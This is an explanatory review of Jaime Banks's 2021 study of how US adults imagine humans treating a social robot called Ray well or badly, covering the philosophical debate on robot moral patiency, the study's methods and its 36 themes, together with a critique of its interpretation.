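# Jaime Banks's "From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy", a study of how people imagine robots being treated well and badly

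## The question the study asked

*From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (2021) is a study by the communication researcher Jaime Banks, then at Texas Tech University, of how people imagine humans treating social robots, which interact with people through speech, gesture or other social signals. Banks showed 442 US adults a video of a robot called Ray and had them write short stories in which a human treats Ray in a particular way, such as with care or betrayal. She sorted the actions in the stories into 36 kinds, including guarding the robot, befriending it, exploiting it and shutting it away. She interpreted the stories as showing that people treat robots well by playing down the distinction between human and machine, and badly by insisting on it.

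A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly, and a moral patient can be treated rightly or wrongly. When a boy kicks a dog, the boy is the agent, which is why people blame him, and the dog is the patient. A healthy adult is usually both. A newborn baby is only a patient, since nobody holds it responsible for anything.

Engineers at Boston Dynamics kicked their dog-shaped robot, Spot, to show that it could keep its balance, and some people who saw this felt sorry for it. The philosopher Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Why Care About Robots?*, quotes one of them: "Kicking a dog, even a robot dog, just seems wrong."

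### Can, should, and do people think so

Banks separates three questions that are mixed together in a reaction like this. The first is whether a robot can be a moral patient at all. She calls this an operational question because it depends on what the machine is capable of. Philosophers have proposed emotion, consciousness and self-interest as qualifying properties, and less demanding ones such as autonomy, interactivity or having goals. A common requirement is the capacity to feel pain or pleasure.

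Whether people should treat a robot as a moral patient is an ethical question, and one can answer yes without appealing to anything inside the robot. Kant held that a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer earn its keep does the dog no wrong, but damages his own humane qualities, which he has a duty to other people to exercise. Coeckelbergh describes how the same argument applies to robots. Banks would class it as indirect consideration, where the robot matters for the sake of something else, rather than direct consideration, where it matters for its own sake.

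She takes these first two questions from the philosopher David Gunkel and adds a third, whether people perceive a robot as a moral patient. She studies only the third, which is a factual question about people. Its answer can differ from the answers to the other two. Viewers pitied Spot although it very probably felt nothing, and slaveholding societies denied moral standing to people who could certainly suffer. Banks became interested in perception at a robotics conference in 2017, where she saw her face flash across the visual field of Valkyrie, NASA's humanoid robot. "I felt like the robot was someone," she recalls in Syracuse University's *The Rise of AI Companionship*, and she wondered whether other people saw minds in machines the same way.

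Banks studies what she calls the perceived moral patient, which in general terms is an entity that somebody thinks of as an object of moral concern. Her working definition is narrower. A robot is a perceived moral patient for an observer if the observer's mental model of it, meaning their working idea of what it is and how it behaves, includes some belief that it "can benefit or suffer at the hands of others". One visitor to a trade fair can therefore perceive a robot as a moral patient while another sees the same robot as a piece of equipment, and the definition leaves open which of them is right.

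Banks had a practical reason for treating a robot's status as a moral patient as something the observer perceives. In earlier experiments she had tried to produce particular reactions by changing a robot's behaviour, but this was unreliable. How people perceived the behaviour had more effect than its form. She thinks this is probably because people differ in how they understand what robots are and how they work. Studying these differences is necessary to explain why two people can watch the same robot, hear the same life story and still disagree. Other researchers had looked for the source of moral concern in the robot's sentience, its suffering or the life story an experimenter gave it.

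Mental models are hard to uncover, though. Banks notes that people often won't grant robots moral status outright, even when they judge a robot's good and bad deeds much as they would a human's. A direct question would probably miss some of what people believe, so she asked for stories, from which she could infer beliefs the writers might not have stated.

Her two definitions don't quite match, and the difference is important. Believing that humans can benefit or harm a thing doesn't require believing that they owe it anything. A car benefits from an oil change and is harmed without one, but an owner who skips it does not wrong the car. A participant who wrote that someone broke the terms of Ray's warranty might have had either belief in mind, and the working definition counts both.

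### Does it matter what people perceive?

Philosophers disagree about whether perceptions like these have any bearing on the moral status that robots really have.

Coeckelbergh writes that people usually decide an entity's moral standing by a syllogism: all entities with certain properties have a certain standing; this entity has those properties; therefore it has that standing. Robots fail this test because they are not conscious. Coeckelbergh doubts both premises. People have been sure before about which kinds of being count, and they were wrong about slaves and animals. People also can't observe another creature's mind directly to check which properties it has. His deeper objection is that the procedure examines the entity from a distance, while in life people meet an animal or a robot in a concrete situation, with a history and a language already in place. He therefore calls moral standing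 "the outcome of the process of relation and interaction".

He cites as evidence an experiment by the robot ethicist Kate Darling, who asked people to smash hexbugs, small toy robots that look nothing like humans. Participants hesitated more when Darling had introduced the toy with a name or a lifelike backstory. Gunkel reaches a similar position through the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics comes before any account of what exists. On this view, people first encounter another and have to respond, and only later ask what the other is.

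Coeckelbergh advises us to be patient and less certain about the standing of any entity. He doesn't declare that robots have rights, and he doubts that individuals could give robots a new status just by talking about them differently, because a whole society's habits of speech already frame them as things.

Coeckelbergh's position makes it hard to say that people were *wrong* about slaves. That judgment requires that slaves had moral standing even while their society refused to see it, but he treats standing as the outcome of social relations. His view is easier to defend as an account of how people come to grant standing, and he himself uses the word "descriptively" when he draws it from Darling's results.

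In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, the computer scientist Bryson (2016) starts from a premise that Coeckelbergh could accept, that societies construct moral status rather than discover it through science. Some ethical systems already extend moral protection to particular books and flags. Bryson argues that people can only decide how to treat a natural creature, but with robots they also decide what to build, and so which obligations to take on. Bryson complains that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel saw that people construct moral status but neglected the choice of what to build.

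Bryson then asks who would gain if people built robots that were moral patients. She thinks humans would mostly get a boost to their egos and perhaps, in the long run, a simpler way to control very complex AI. She weighs this against a loss of human responsibility. Customers might spend on a robot what their children or parents need, and citizens might blame a robot for needless deaths in a war when they should blame a politician. The machines would lose nothing if engineers left out the fear of injury, the longing for status and the capacity to suffer, unless one believes that beings nobody has built have rights. "We are therefore obliged not to build AI we are obliged to," Bryson writes. Her main claim is that making AI a moral patient is a deliberate and avoidable act. She also proposes that avoiding it is the most ethical course, but calls this open to debate.

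She would give little weight to people's pity for Spot. People can attribute patiency even to plush toys, and she expects anyone who sells robots to exploit this tendency. She wants designers to make it clear to owners that a robot is a machine, so that people can enjoy responding to it emotionally, as they do to fictional characters, and still know what it is.

Bryson and Coeckelbergh agree that humans confer moral status, but they disagree about how much authority to give the impulse to confer it. Coeckelbergh wants people to take the impulse seriously before they theorise, and Bryson wants engineers to avoid exploiting it. She says that we can stay agnostic about machine experience because we know how to build systems that do not suffer. This is a weak point in her case and the strongest part of his, because he doubts that anyone has this sort of knowledge about other entities.

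Banks takes no side and puts the criteria for "can" and "should" outside the scope of her work. She also mentions that Peter Asaro, another writer on robot ethics, has suggested robots may one day demand their rights without waiting for humans to decide. Her method is closer to the relational view. She justifies studying people's ideas with Coeckelbergh's remark that a robot may appear as a "quasi-other", and Gunkel was the journal's editor for her article. But readers don't have to accept the relational view to use her results. Coeckelbergh could read them as evidence of how moral standing begins to form, and Bryson could read them as a measure of how easily a manufacturer could start that process.

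### Two theories

Banks wanted to find out what people consider good and bad treatment of a robot. She took her list of the ways treatment can be good or bad from moral foundations theory, developed by Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists. According to the theory, people make moral judgements by intuition, and these intuitions belong to several distinct concerns, or foundations, each of which can be upheld or violated. Care and fairness emphasise the rights of individuals, while loyalty, authority and purity emphasise the cohesion of groups. Ravi Iyer and colleagues proposed liberty as an additional foundation in 2012, in research on libertarians, and Banks groups it with care and fairness. She also reviewed earlier research on robots under each foundation.

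| Foundation | What it concerns | What earlier robot research looked at |
|---|---|---|
| Care/harm | The pleasure and pain of others, bodily or psychological | Empathy with robots in pain; abuse of robots |
| Fairness/unfairness | Reciprocity, fair chances, cheating | Ignoring a robot's instructions in a joint task; bargaining games |
| Loyalty/betrayal | Bonds within families, teams and nations | Favouring robots on one's own team; keeping a robot's secret |
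| Authority/subversion | Deferring to superiors or undermining them | Obeying or disobeying a robot |
| Purity/degradation | Avoiding contamination | Bacteria on companion robots; sex robots |
| Liberty/oppression | Resisting control and domination | Attitudes to robot rights |

Asking about six moral concerns gave Banks a broader range of answers than asking only about harm would have. But the six come from a theory about human morality, even though she goes on to fault other researchers for carrying human standards over to robots. Purity is especially awkward to apply to robots, as she acknowledges, because the theory ties it to the integrity of living bodies. Participants decided for themselves what keeping a robot pure might involve, but they didn't choose purity as a topic, so a story about it doesn't show that the writer had ever connected it with robots before.

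Banks studied the robot through what humans do to it because of moral typecasting, a theory that Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published in 2009. Gray and Wegner hold that the more people see someone as a moral agent, the less they see them as a moral patient, and the reverse. Between two parties, the roles therefore complement each other. When a boy kicks a dog, the more responsible he seems for the kick, the more the dog seems like its victim. Seeing a victim can also lead people to see a culprit. The theory covers good deeds as well as bad ones.

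From this Banks infers that the human's part in a story reveals the robot's. If a participant has a human act deliberately towards Ray, for good or ill, then Ray is to that extent the patient, and a researcher can learn how people see robots by classifying what the humans do. (Banks writes that the robot's patiency is "inversely related" to the human's agency. On the theory as she states it, those two rise together, and the inverse relation holds within each party.)

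The inference assumes that typecasting applies to robots, which researchers later tested. Even if it does, the inference has a weakness, because Banks's written prompts asked for stories in which a human acted and Ray was acted upon. Even a participant who thought of robots as appliances had to cast Ray as a patient.

### What earlier experiments had left out

By 2021 there was plenty of research on how people treat robots, but the work on robots as possible victims was mostly about harm and empathy. Banks cites findings that people feel more empathy for human-shaped robots than for machine-like ones, and that they are more verbally aggressive towards a robot they think has less of a mind. Other psychologists had suggested the reverse, that people may infer a mind because they have watched something suffer.

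Much of the research under the other foundations was about something else. Studies of obedience to robots were largely about trust in a machine's skill. Researchers who had people bargain with robots tended to treat fairness as a strategy, and those who studied robot staff in hospitality looked at customers' loyalty to the brand. Banks did find exceptions. Peter Kahn and colleagues reported that children thought a robot deserved fair treatment, though not necessarily liberty. In a later experiment, they found that people were more likely to give away a robot's secret if the robot had shown only rudimentary social behaviour.

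Banks objected to the design of such studies as well as their range. Experimenters tended to decide in advance what should matter in the treatment of a robot, often based on what matters to people, and to measure it with explicit tests. Some considered the robot in isolation, with no human acting on it, although a moral event needs both an agent and a patient. A researcher who shows people a robot in pain can learn how they respond to pain, but not whether they would have thought of pain unprompted or thought first of a flat battery. Banks therefore asked an open question: "How do people understand robot moral patiency as a function of human action?"

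## How the stories were collected and sorted

### The participants

Banks recruited her 442 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. She matched them roughly to the US population on sex, race, age and political ideology, which gave her a wider range of people than a class of students would have. The sample could still differ from the population in other ways. People on Prolific tend to know more about technology than Americans in general, and people who thought that robots experience nothing may have skipped a survey about "how robots might experience the world".

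The participants had little experience with social robots, averaging 1.95 on a scale from 1 (no experience at all) to 7 (extremely high experience). They liked social robots fairly well, averaging 4.77 out of 7. Their inexperience suits a study of ordinary ideas about robots, since few members of the public have met one. But inexperienced people know robots mostly from films and the news, so a participant could borrow a familiar plot without thinking it applied to any real machine. Those who wrote about welcoming "robot overlords" may have done this.

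Banks removed 43 responses because they came from inattentive participants or probable bots, were nonsense, or did not clearly address the prompt. She recruited a replacement for each. Most of this screening is routine in online surveys, but the last criterion is less neutral because it might have excluded someone who replied only that a machine has no feelings to hurt.

Banks describes the results as a starting point, limited to the United States in late 2020. The stories reflect that period. For example, when she asked how a human might contaminate Ray, the suggestions included coughing on it without a mask.

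### Three robots called Ray

Banks randomly assigned each participant to a video of one of three robots. Robothespian is a human-sized android with a face projected onto its head, Hexa is a six-legged robot that looks like a spider, and Clicbot is a modular robot. Banks set up Clicbot as a single stationary unit with one eye, after checking a database for features shared by the least humanlike robots. All three robots called themselves Ray and gave the same speech. Banks dubbed Robothespian's synthetic female voice over the other two, so the robots differed only in what viewers could see.

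In the speech, Ray gives its name and says it exists in the world partly as humans do and partly differently. It says its sophisticated body and computing equipment let it take part in various activities, and that it looks for special and interesting things when it goes out into the world. Banks wanted the speech to allow viewers to see Ray as a moral patient without requiring them to, and to show that Ray could meet people and encounter good and bad things.

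Clicbot introduced itself in a human voice and went looking for interesting things, which already made it something like a character in a story. It had a purpose that somebody could frustrate, for instance by shutting it in a room. The introduction was therefore less neutral than it sounds. Participants might have found less to write about if Banks had shown Clicbot standing silently on a workbench, so the results apply best to robots that talk about themselves.

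Banks combined the answers about all three robots because she wanted patterns that hold for social robots in general. However, a pattern in the combined stories could belong mainly to one robot. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), 201 people watched videos of humans physically mistreating robots, and whether they extended moral consideration to a robot depended on how humanlike it was. There are signs of differences in Banks's data too. In *Perceived Moral Patiency of Social Robots*, Estrella (2024) compared the most frequent words in the stories about each robot. In stories about harm, participants wrote mostly of "breaking" one robot, while they had people "knock" another over. For the third, they more often imagined people giving it false information than hurting it physically. Banks also acknowledges that three robots are a small selection, and there are many other designs even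 within these three types.

She also names the video as a limitation, since it was short and showed Ray outside any real setting. Her later work gives some support to this concern. In *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, Banks (2024) found that when people watched Robothespian on video, their ratings of its mind, morality, capacity for pain and trustworthiness rose and fell together. When she repeated the study in person with 42 students, some of whom met the robot and others a human, the ratings of the robot no longer did so. Those who met the robot often found it unsettling because its air-driven muscles hissed and its eyes stared or darted. Banks suggests that viewers may respond to a robot on video as they do to a media character. The students were also younger and more international than the online participants, and most were studying information science, so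 the video may not explain the difference.

### The prompts

After giving their first impressions of Ray, participants wrote their stories. To avoid tiring them out, Banks randomly assigned each person three of the six moral foundations, then randomly picked the upholding or the violating version of each. For example, one person might write about care, betrayal and purity, but nobody wrote about both sides of the same foundation. Comparing the stories about care with the stories about harm therefore means comparing two groups of writers, and no participant had to work out what separates good treatment from bad.

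Every prompt began with the same scene, in which Ray goes out into the world as usual and meets a human who treats it in a certain way. In the harm prompt, Banks asked what it would look like for a human to treat Ray harshly, with disregard for its physical, mental or emotional well-being. In the fairness prompt, she asked what it would look like for a human to support justice for Ray, treat it equally, or allow it the same rights and opportunities as others. Participants then wrote a three-to-five-sentence story about such a situation.

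Banks probably needed to include some explanation, because many people would be puzzled by a bare request for a story about loyalty to a robot, and their answers might have had little in common. But her explanations contain much of what a sceptic would dispute. The harm prompt assumes that Ray has mental and emotional well-being, and the fairness prompt introduces the idea that it might have rights. The subversion prompt refers to Ray's authority, status and knowledge.

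The wording of the prompts affects how much a story can show. One participant wrote about a human who creates and signs petitions for laws to protect robots from exploitation. This is less striking because the fairness prompt already mentions justice and rights. No prompt mentions a warranty, so the participant who brought one up drew on their own idea of what can go wrong for a machine.

Banks could have asked simply for a story about a human meeting Ray. She would then have learned how many people raise a moral issue unprompted, but she might have received hardly any stories about purity or authority. She accepts that different wording could have produced different stories. Even a short text can influence responses, as an experiment in her 2024 research showed. Before watching the video, 422 people read a single line that affirmed or denied one of Ray's traits, such as a statement that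 the robot had "no authentic intelligence". Those who read an affirming line rated Ray higher, and not only on the trait it mentioned. The 2021 prompts were longer, and in all twelve Banks assumed that a human could treat Ray well or badly.

The stories may not show what their writers believe about robots, since someone can write about a lonely teapot without believing that teapots get lonely. Banks relies on the idea that people's narratives show how they understand the things they describe, and she cites research by Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle on how people explain robots' behaviour. But explaining something a robot has done is a different task from making up something a human might do to it.

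I think the stories are better evidence of which ideas about robots people can come up with than of how many people hold them.

To count how many people believe AIs can have experiences, researchers need to ask them directly. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated how much various entities can experience, and they rated many AIs about the same as a rock. Even the highest-rated AI, a robot dog called Jennie, scored far below an ant.

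### How many stories there were

If 442 people each wrote three stories, Banks had 1,326 stories, or about 110 for each of the twelve prompts. That is plenty for finding out what kinds of action people think of, but each combination of robot and prompt has only about 37 stories, which is a small number for comparing robots.

In *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies*, Banks (2025) used the stories again to compare the three robots, but reported 1,395 stories by 465 people. That is still three stories each, but 69 more stories and 23 more people than in 2021. The abstract cites the 2021 study as the source of the stories and doesn't explain the difference. Restoring the 43 removed responses would not account for it, since that would make 485 people.

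### From stories to themes

Banks sorted the stories by thematic analysis, a way of reading a body of text for recurring ideas. She worked in six stages, which she adapted from the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke:

1. She read the answers closely.
2. She gave a code, or short label, to each separate human action, intention or attitude.
3. She removed duplicate codes.
4. She grouped similar codes into categories, then into subthemes, and then into themes, revising the groups as she went.
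5. She checked the themes against the original stories.
6. She named and defined each theme.

Banks did this separately for each prompt. In one care story, a human asks whether Ray is lost, looks up directions on a phone and accompanies Ray to its destination. Banks treated this as removing Ray from a problematic situation, part of the theme "Guard".

The procedure let Banks take the categories from the stories instead of deciding beforehand what should matter, which she had criticized earlier experiments for doing. But she did decide beforehand to look for what the humans do, so her themes can miss differences in how writers imagine the robot. Suppose one participant has a human kick Ray and describes Ray's pain, while another has a human kick Ray and mentions only the repair bill. Both stories would count towards the same theme because they contain a physical attack, although only the first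 writer has imagined a robot that suffers.

A class of action became a theme if it helped answer the research question and made up at least 10% of the coded mentions for its prompt. The threshold keeps one writer's odd idea from becoming a finding. Some of the most memorable details did not meet these criteria, including violating a robot's warranty and supporting an AI uprising, the two ideas in Banks's title.

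The threshold applies to mentions, and a single story could contain several mentions of the same theme, so it doesn't show what share of people raised that theme. Banks counted 131 mentions of physical attack, for example, in answers to a prompt that only about 110 people received.

Banks sorted the stories for each prompt into three themes. It would be surprising if all twelve sets of stories naturally fell into three groups, and another researcher might have divided some of them into two or five. Banks was the sole author and doesn't report that anyone else sorted the stories independently. She acknowledges that her perspective shaped the analysis, that hers is one of several possible interpretations, and that she could not ask participants what they had meant. She put the data online with a written account of how she reached each set of themes, so other researchers can try sorting the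 stories themselves.

### The answers left out

Banks excluded answers that misunderstood the prompt or did not address it, answers in which she could find no human action or attitude, and answers that totally rejected the prompt's premise. The last exclusion affects the meaning of the results more than any other decision in the analysis.

Excluding replies that nobody can be unfair to a machine makes sense for Banks's purpose, because she wanted to classify the things humans might do to robots and those replies gave her nothing to classify. But anyone who wants to know whether ordinary people think robots can be wronged needs those replies, because they are the clearest evidence that some people don't. Everyone whose answer contributed to the 36 themes had gone along with the premise that robots can be wronged, at least for the length of a story, so the themes could look the same whether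 2% of participants had rejected it or 40%.

The article does not give the number of answers that Banks excluded, and readers cannot work it out from the number of mentions. The three subversion themes have 94 mentions in total, while the three care themes have 293. The subversion total could be lower because more people rejected the idea of a robot with authority, because they wrote about fewer actions, or because their ideas were too varied to reach the threshold.

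Doubters were probably not rare. When Banks asked people directly in 2024 about Ray's mind, morality, trustworthiness and capacity for pain, nearly all the average ratings were below the middle of the scale. Those ratings don't give an estimate for 2021, because a person can doubt that a robot feels pain and still be willing to write a story about one.

The exclusion also means that Banks treats the same opinion differently depending on whether a character or a participant expresses it. In the harm stories, some humans tell Ray "You are just a robot", and Banks classifies this as mistreatment, under the theme "Objectify". If a participant had written the same sentence as their own view and refused to write a story, she would have left the response out.

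## What people wrote and how Banks read it

The answers that Banks kept gave her 36 themes. The number after each theme is how many times she counted it.

| Good treatment | Themes | Bad treatment | Themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Engage 126, Affirm 92, Guard 75 | Harm | Attack (physical) 131, Attack (verbal) 54, Objectify 51 |
| Fairness | Humanize 84, Elevate 48, Redress 34 | Unfairness | Separate 108, Compromise 76, Delete 44 |
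| Loyalty | Bond 106, Protect 91, Serve 77 | Betrayal | Exploit 73, Deceive 62, Discard 45 |
| Authority | Acquiesce 99, Venerate 91, Petition 53 | Subversion | Resist 41, Invalidate 29, Reject 24 |
| Purity | Preserve 123, Manage 101, Curate 36 | Degradation | Injure 68, Corrupt 53, Manipulate 29 |
| Liberty | Cultivate 97, Cede 45, Construct 32 | Oppression | Restrict 66, Diminish 35, Force 32 |

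Some of the names need explaining. "Compromise" means putting Ray's safety or resources at risk, and "Delete" means acting as if Ray had no will or worth of its own. "Petition" means asking Ray for help, "Curate" means choosing what it reads and watches, "Cede" means leaving it alone, and "Construct" means building freedom into its hardware or software.

The counts are of mentions, so one story in which a character kicks Ray and then throws it into a fire could account for two of the 131 physical attacks. A theme can't appear in more stories than it has mentions, so "Objectify", with 51 mentions, appears in at most 51 of the roughly 110 harm stories. The counts also show roughly which themes were common within a prompt. They are less useful for comparing prompts, because a story about a pleasant afternoon with Ray may contain a greeting, a walk and a chat, while a story about harm may describe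 only a single kick. That may be why the good prompt has more mentions than the bad one in every pair except fairness.

### Some of the stories

In one care story, a child spends the day building small piles of rocks and is delighted that Ray finds them "good and beautiful". In another, a human won't touch Ray without its permission. Banks puts both under "Affirm". The stories give Ray aesthetic taste and a say over its own body, though the care prompt mentioned only kindness and gentleness towards its well-being.

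The harm stories under "Objectify" include one where a human removes parts of Ray and sells them for scrap. Banks points out that such a character may not intend any harm, since they may not believe that Ray can be harmed. The writer still presents the sale as mistreatment, even if the character sees only scrap metal. A story about smashing Ray is harder to interpret, because the character could be trying to hurt Ray or could be vandalizing an object, as people do with bus shelters.

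Many of the unfairness stories resemble past discrimination against people. A public place puts up a sign that says "no AI allowed", and a boss won't hire Ray because it is a machine. When Ray arrives at a deli in a party of four, the hostess asks, "Excuse me, but don't you mean 3?" She leaves Ray out of the count without damaging it or taking anything from it. Nobody could insult a car in this way. This is among the clearest excerpts Banks prints in which a writer imagines a robot being wronged and not merely damaged.

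In the authority stories, by contrast, the human receives most of the benefit, and it can be hard to see what Ray gets out of being treated well. Under "Petition", people go to Ray for practical advice, and one writer values it for giving information without "an emotional tone".

Participants described two ways to keep Ray, the robot, pure. Some had humans clean Ray or shield its body from damage, which Banks calls "Preserve". Others protected its innocence by letting it watch the Hallmark Channel and *Leave It to Beaver*, keeping it away from commercials and books about murder, and talking to it about the weather. The themes about Ray's experiences and information, "Manage" and "Curate", have 137 mentions between them, compared with 123 for "Preserve".

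### The warranty and the uprising

The two rare details in the title of *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* come from different sets of stories. The warranty appears in the unfairness stories, under "Compromise", where a human treats Ray "in a way that would violate whatever warranty was given". The uprising comes from the loyalty stories, and Banks says loyalty to a robot could include siding with it against humans and supporting an AI uprising. She doesn't quote the uprising story, but under "Serve" she quotes a similar one about a human "willing to turn against other humans in support of Ray".

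The two details imply very different robots, one a product under warranty and the other a robot with a cause of its own. Banks uses these and other details to suggest that people's ideas about wronging a robot are similar, but not identical, to their ideas about wronging a human. The details illustrate how widely the stories range, but they are poor evidence of what participants usually had in mind. A reader who knows only the title could easily overestimate how many people wrote about revolution.

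### Bringing the robot in, or reducing it to a thing

Banks's main claim is that whether people see a social robot as more like a human or more like a machine shapes how they treat it. Social robots have some features of each, so a person who meets one has to decide which it is closer to. Banks calls the division people draw between humans and machines the ontological boundary. In her account, good treatment follows the norms people apply to humans and so brings the robot into human society, while bad treatment rejects those norms, or applies the ones that suit machines, and so reduces the robot to a thing.

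Banks's best support comes from three pairs of prompts whose good and bad themes are nearly opposite. In the care stories, humans engage with Ray and affirm that it is a person, while in the harm stories they objectify it. In the fairness stories, they humanize Ray or raise its status, while in the unfairness stories they separate it from humans or deny that it matters. Loyal humans make friends with Ray, and disloyal ones discard it like an unneeded object.

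The counts support what the claim says about good treatment better than what it says about bad treatment. "Engage" and "Affirm" make up 74% of the mentions in the care themes, and "Humanize" and "Elevate" make up 80% in the fairness themes. "Separate" and "Delete" account for 67% of unfairness, but "Objectify" accounts for only 22% of harm and "Discard" for 25% of betrayal. These shares are rough because the themes overlap. "Exploit", for example, includes some stories in which people treat Ray as a tool or as property. Still, most harm mentions are physical attacks, and a person can attack a robot without any view about what kind of thing it is.

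Banks finds no such open contrast in the other three pairs, only hints of it: some humans deny that a robot could have authority at all, some degrade Ray by hacking it, and some writers assume that robots start out unfree and that somebody has to liberate them. The oppression stories include reducing Ray to a toy or a piece of property, under "Diminish", but the liberty stories don't show the opposite, since their humans mostly teach Ray, help it or leave it alone.

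She also notes that some good treatment depends on Ray being different from humans. In one liberty story, engineers give Ray freedom by designing flexible limbs and programming it to interpret its own inputs, which nobody can do for a person. In the authority stories, humans defer to Ray because it is faster and more accurate than they are. Other good treatment serves human interests. People may keep bad information away from Ray so that Ray doesn't pass it on to its users, and one loyal human understands that Ray is "a useful resource".

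Many of the themes, including "Guard", "Attack", "Serve" and "Deceive", could apply equally to humans. Banks takes this as a sign that a robot's likeness to humans matters to people. But people also guard, attack, serve and deceive animals. One participant wrote about giving Ray a squirt of oil "as I would give a dog a treat", which is affectionate without making Ray human. A dog can be wronged, and its owner treats it well by learning what dogs need. Some of the kindest stories about Ray follow this pattern. In one, a human cleans it every day with an alcohol wipe. Another interpretation is that good treatment means paying attention to what Ray needs, whatever kind of thing it is. This fits the care and loyalty stories about as well as Banks's interpretation, although it explains less about fairness.

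It is also unclear whether telling Ray "You are just a robot" leads a person to mistreat it or is an excuse they come up with afterwards. Banks's claim suggests the first, but the stories are compatible with both. She asks for experiments to test the claim.

### The warranty as a right to healthcare

Banks also tries to explain how people manage to think morally about machines at all. She noticed that the concepts of information, intelligence, standards and operation kept appearing in the stories. All four apply to both humans and robots, though in slightly different ways. She suggests that they work as boundary objects, ideas that two groups can share while each understands them in its own way.

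Banks gives the example of a robot's warranty. She compares violating it to violating a human's right to healthcare, since both guarantee that somebody will fix what goes wrong with a body. Someone who has never considered what a robot might be owed still knows what it means to be refused treatment, and the warranty lets them apply that idea to a machine. Banks thinks people could use such ideas to consider a robot's moral status without testing it against human criteria. She adds that designers of interventions could use them either to encourage people to see robots as moral patients or to discourage it.

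A warranty is comparable to healthcare in what it provides, but not in who holds it. The US Federal Trade Commission's guide for businesses describes a warranty as a seller's promise to stand behind a product. The seller makes this promise to customers, so if somebody voids Ray's warranty, Ray's owner loses a claim against the manufacturer. A right to healthcare, by contrast, belongs to the patient. Pet insurance is a closer match, because the contract is with the owner and the treatment goes to the dog. Whether voiding the warranty wrongs Ray then depends on whether Ray is more like the dog or more like a dishwasher, which can't be determined from the warranty.

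The term "boundary object" comes from Star and Griesemer's (1989) *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, a study of a natural history museum in Berkeley. Professional zoologists, amateur collectors, patrons, hired hands and university administrators built up a research collection there together, though they wanted different things from it. Star and Griesemer found that these groups could cooperate without reaching a consensus, helped by sharing certain objects, such as animal species and the terrain of California. Each group could adapt these objects to its own work while everyone still recognised them as the same thing.

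Banks's two groups are humans and machines, or what she calls their "ostensible social worlds". But Ray has no understanding of warranties that could differ from a human's, and it doesn't have to cooperate with anybody over one. Star and Griesemer list animals among the museum's actors, which gives Banks some precedent, but the differing viewpoints they describe belong to people. Her usage also resembles one that Star later objected to. Star (2010) complained in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* that other researchers had mostly taken up the flexible meaning of boundary objects and neglected the rest of the model, including the working arrangements the objects serve.

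"Metaphor" would describe the warranty story well enough, and Banks says these concepts help people think metaphorically. The original sense would fit better if both groups were human. For example, an engineer, a buyer and someone who feels sorry for Ray could agree, for different reasons, that nobody should void its warranty.

Banks's two ideas are also in tension. The first is that people treat robots well by applying human norms to them, and the second is that people can consider a robot's moral status without relying on human criteria. Each could be true of different stories, but Banks doesn't say when people would do one or the other.

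### What the prompts supplied

Banks doesn't compare her themes with the wording of her prompts, but some of the themes mostly repeat ideas from the prompts. Two of the fairness themes, for instance, are about equal treatment and campaigning for rights, which the fairness prompt had raised. The authority prompt describes a human who is "subordinate, obedient, or otherwise respectful", and the themes include obedience and respect. The oppression prompt refers to a human who "enslaves" or "constrains" Ray, and two of the themes are forced labour and confinement.

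Some participants reused whole phrases from the prompts. The liberty prompt is about helping Ray to "determine what it wants to do", and one participant wrote of not impeding Ray's "ability to determine what it wants to do". The words "or otherwise disrespectful" appear in both the subversion prompt and a subversion story.

The fairness pair has the highest shares supporting Banks's claim about the human-machine line, but its wording also comes closest to stating that claim. Asking people to imagine a robot with opportunities "equal to those of others" already invites them to place it alongside humans. The care stories are better evidence because nothing in the care prompt suggests asking Ray's permission or affirming that it is a person.

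Participants supplied other details themselves. In one unfairness story, Ray is charging at a free power outlet when a human tells it to "beat it" and plugs in a phone. The prompt mentioned cheating Ray out of a benefit, but the participant chose electricity as the benefit and assumed Ray was entitled to it because it got there first. In a subversion story, a human alters some data so that Ray's correct analysis comes out wrong. In a degradation story, somebody covers Ray's face so that it can't see. Ray doesn't understand what has happened, and either reports a faulty camera or keeps trying until its battery dies. Ray apparently feels no pain or humiliation, but the writer seems to think that defeating its efforts is bad enough.

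Banks, then, introduced most of the talk of rights, obedience and slavery. Participants wrote about sockets, batteries and data, and had evidently thought about how things could go wrong for a machine in particular. In some exceptions, such as the deli hostess, the writer added a very human kind of slight. But much of the human moral vocabulary in the results was there before anyone started writing, so it is harder to conclude that participants applied human norms to Ray of their own accord.

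### Ray in a box

Humans lock Ray up in both the purity and the oppression stories. Under "Preserve", which counts as good treatment, they put Ray in a box or a case, or keep it "in a secluded place", because "being anywhere in the world would contaminate Ray". Banks notes that this containment could be involuntary. Under "Restrict", which counts as bad treatment, they put Ray in a box, a room or a cage. One human shuts Ray in a room and doesn't let it interact with other beings.

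The same pattern appears in how humans control Ray's access to information. In the purity stories, they decide what Ray may learn and sometimes prevent it from having any experiences. In the oppression stories, they block its senses and keep it from experiencing the world.

Banks asked the purity writers for a human who keeps Ray pure, and the oppression writers for one who limits its independence. The prompt therefore determined whether the confinement was good or bad, and the writers found stories to suit. Many of the purity writers did give their characters a protective motive, and motives matter. People have good reason to judge a hospital that isolates an infectious patient differently from a kidnapper who locks up a victim. But neither group had to say whether locking Ray in a box for its own good would be acceptable, so the themes can't serve as a list of things people approve or disapprove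 of doing to robots.

The purity stories also fit badly with the claim about the boundary between humans and machines. In one of the themes of good treatment, the robot is kept in a case like a collector's doll, which cuts it off from human society.

Banks classified leaving Ray alone as "Cede", meaning respect for a robot's liberty. She later found that "Cede" was most likely to appear in stories about the spider-shaped robot, and suggested that participants probably wanted to keep their distance from it. If so, some of these stories may have reflected a dislike of spiders rather than respect.

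To learn what people think of confining a robot, researchers can ask them to judge a case. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) did this in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* with 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15. Each child talked and played with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator, until an experimenter interrupted their game to put it in a closet. Robovie protested that this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark, but the experimenter told it, "You're just a robot."

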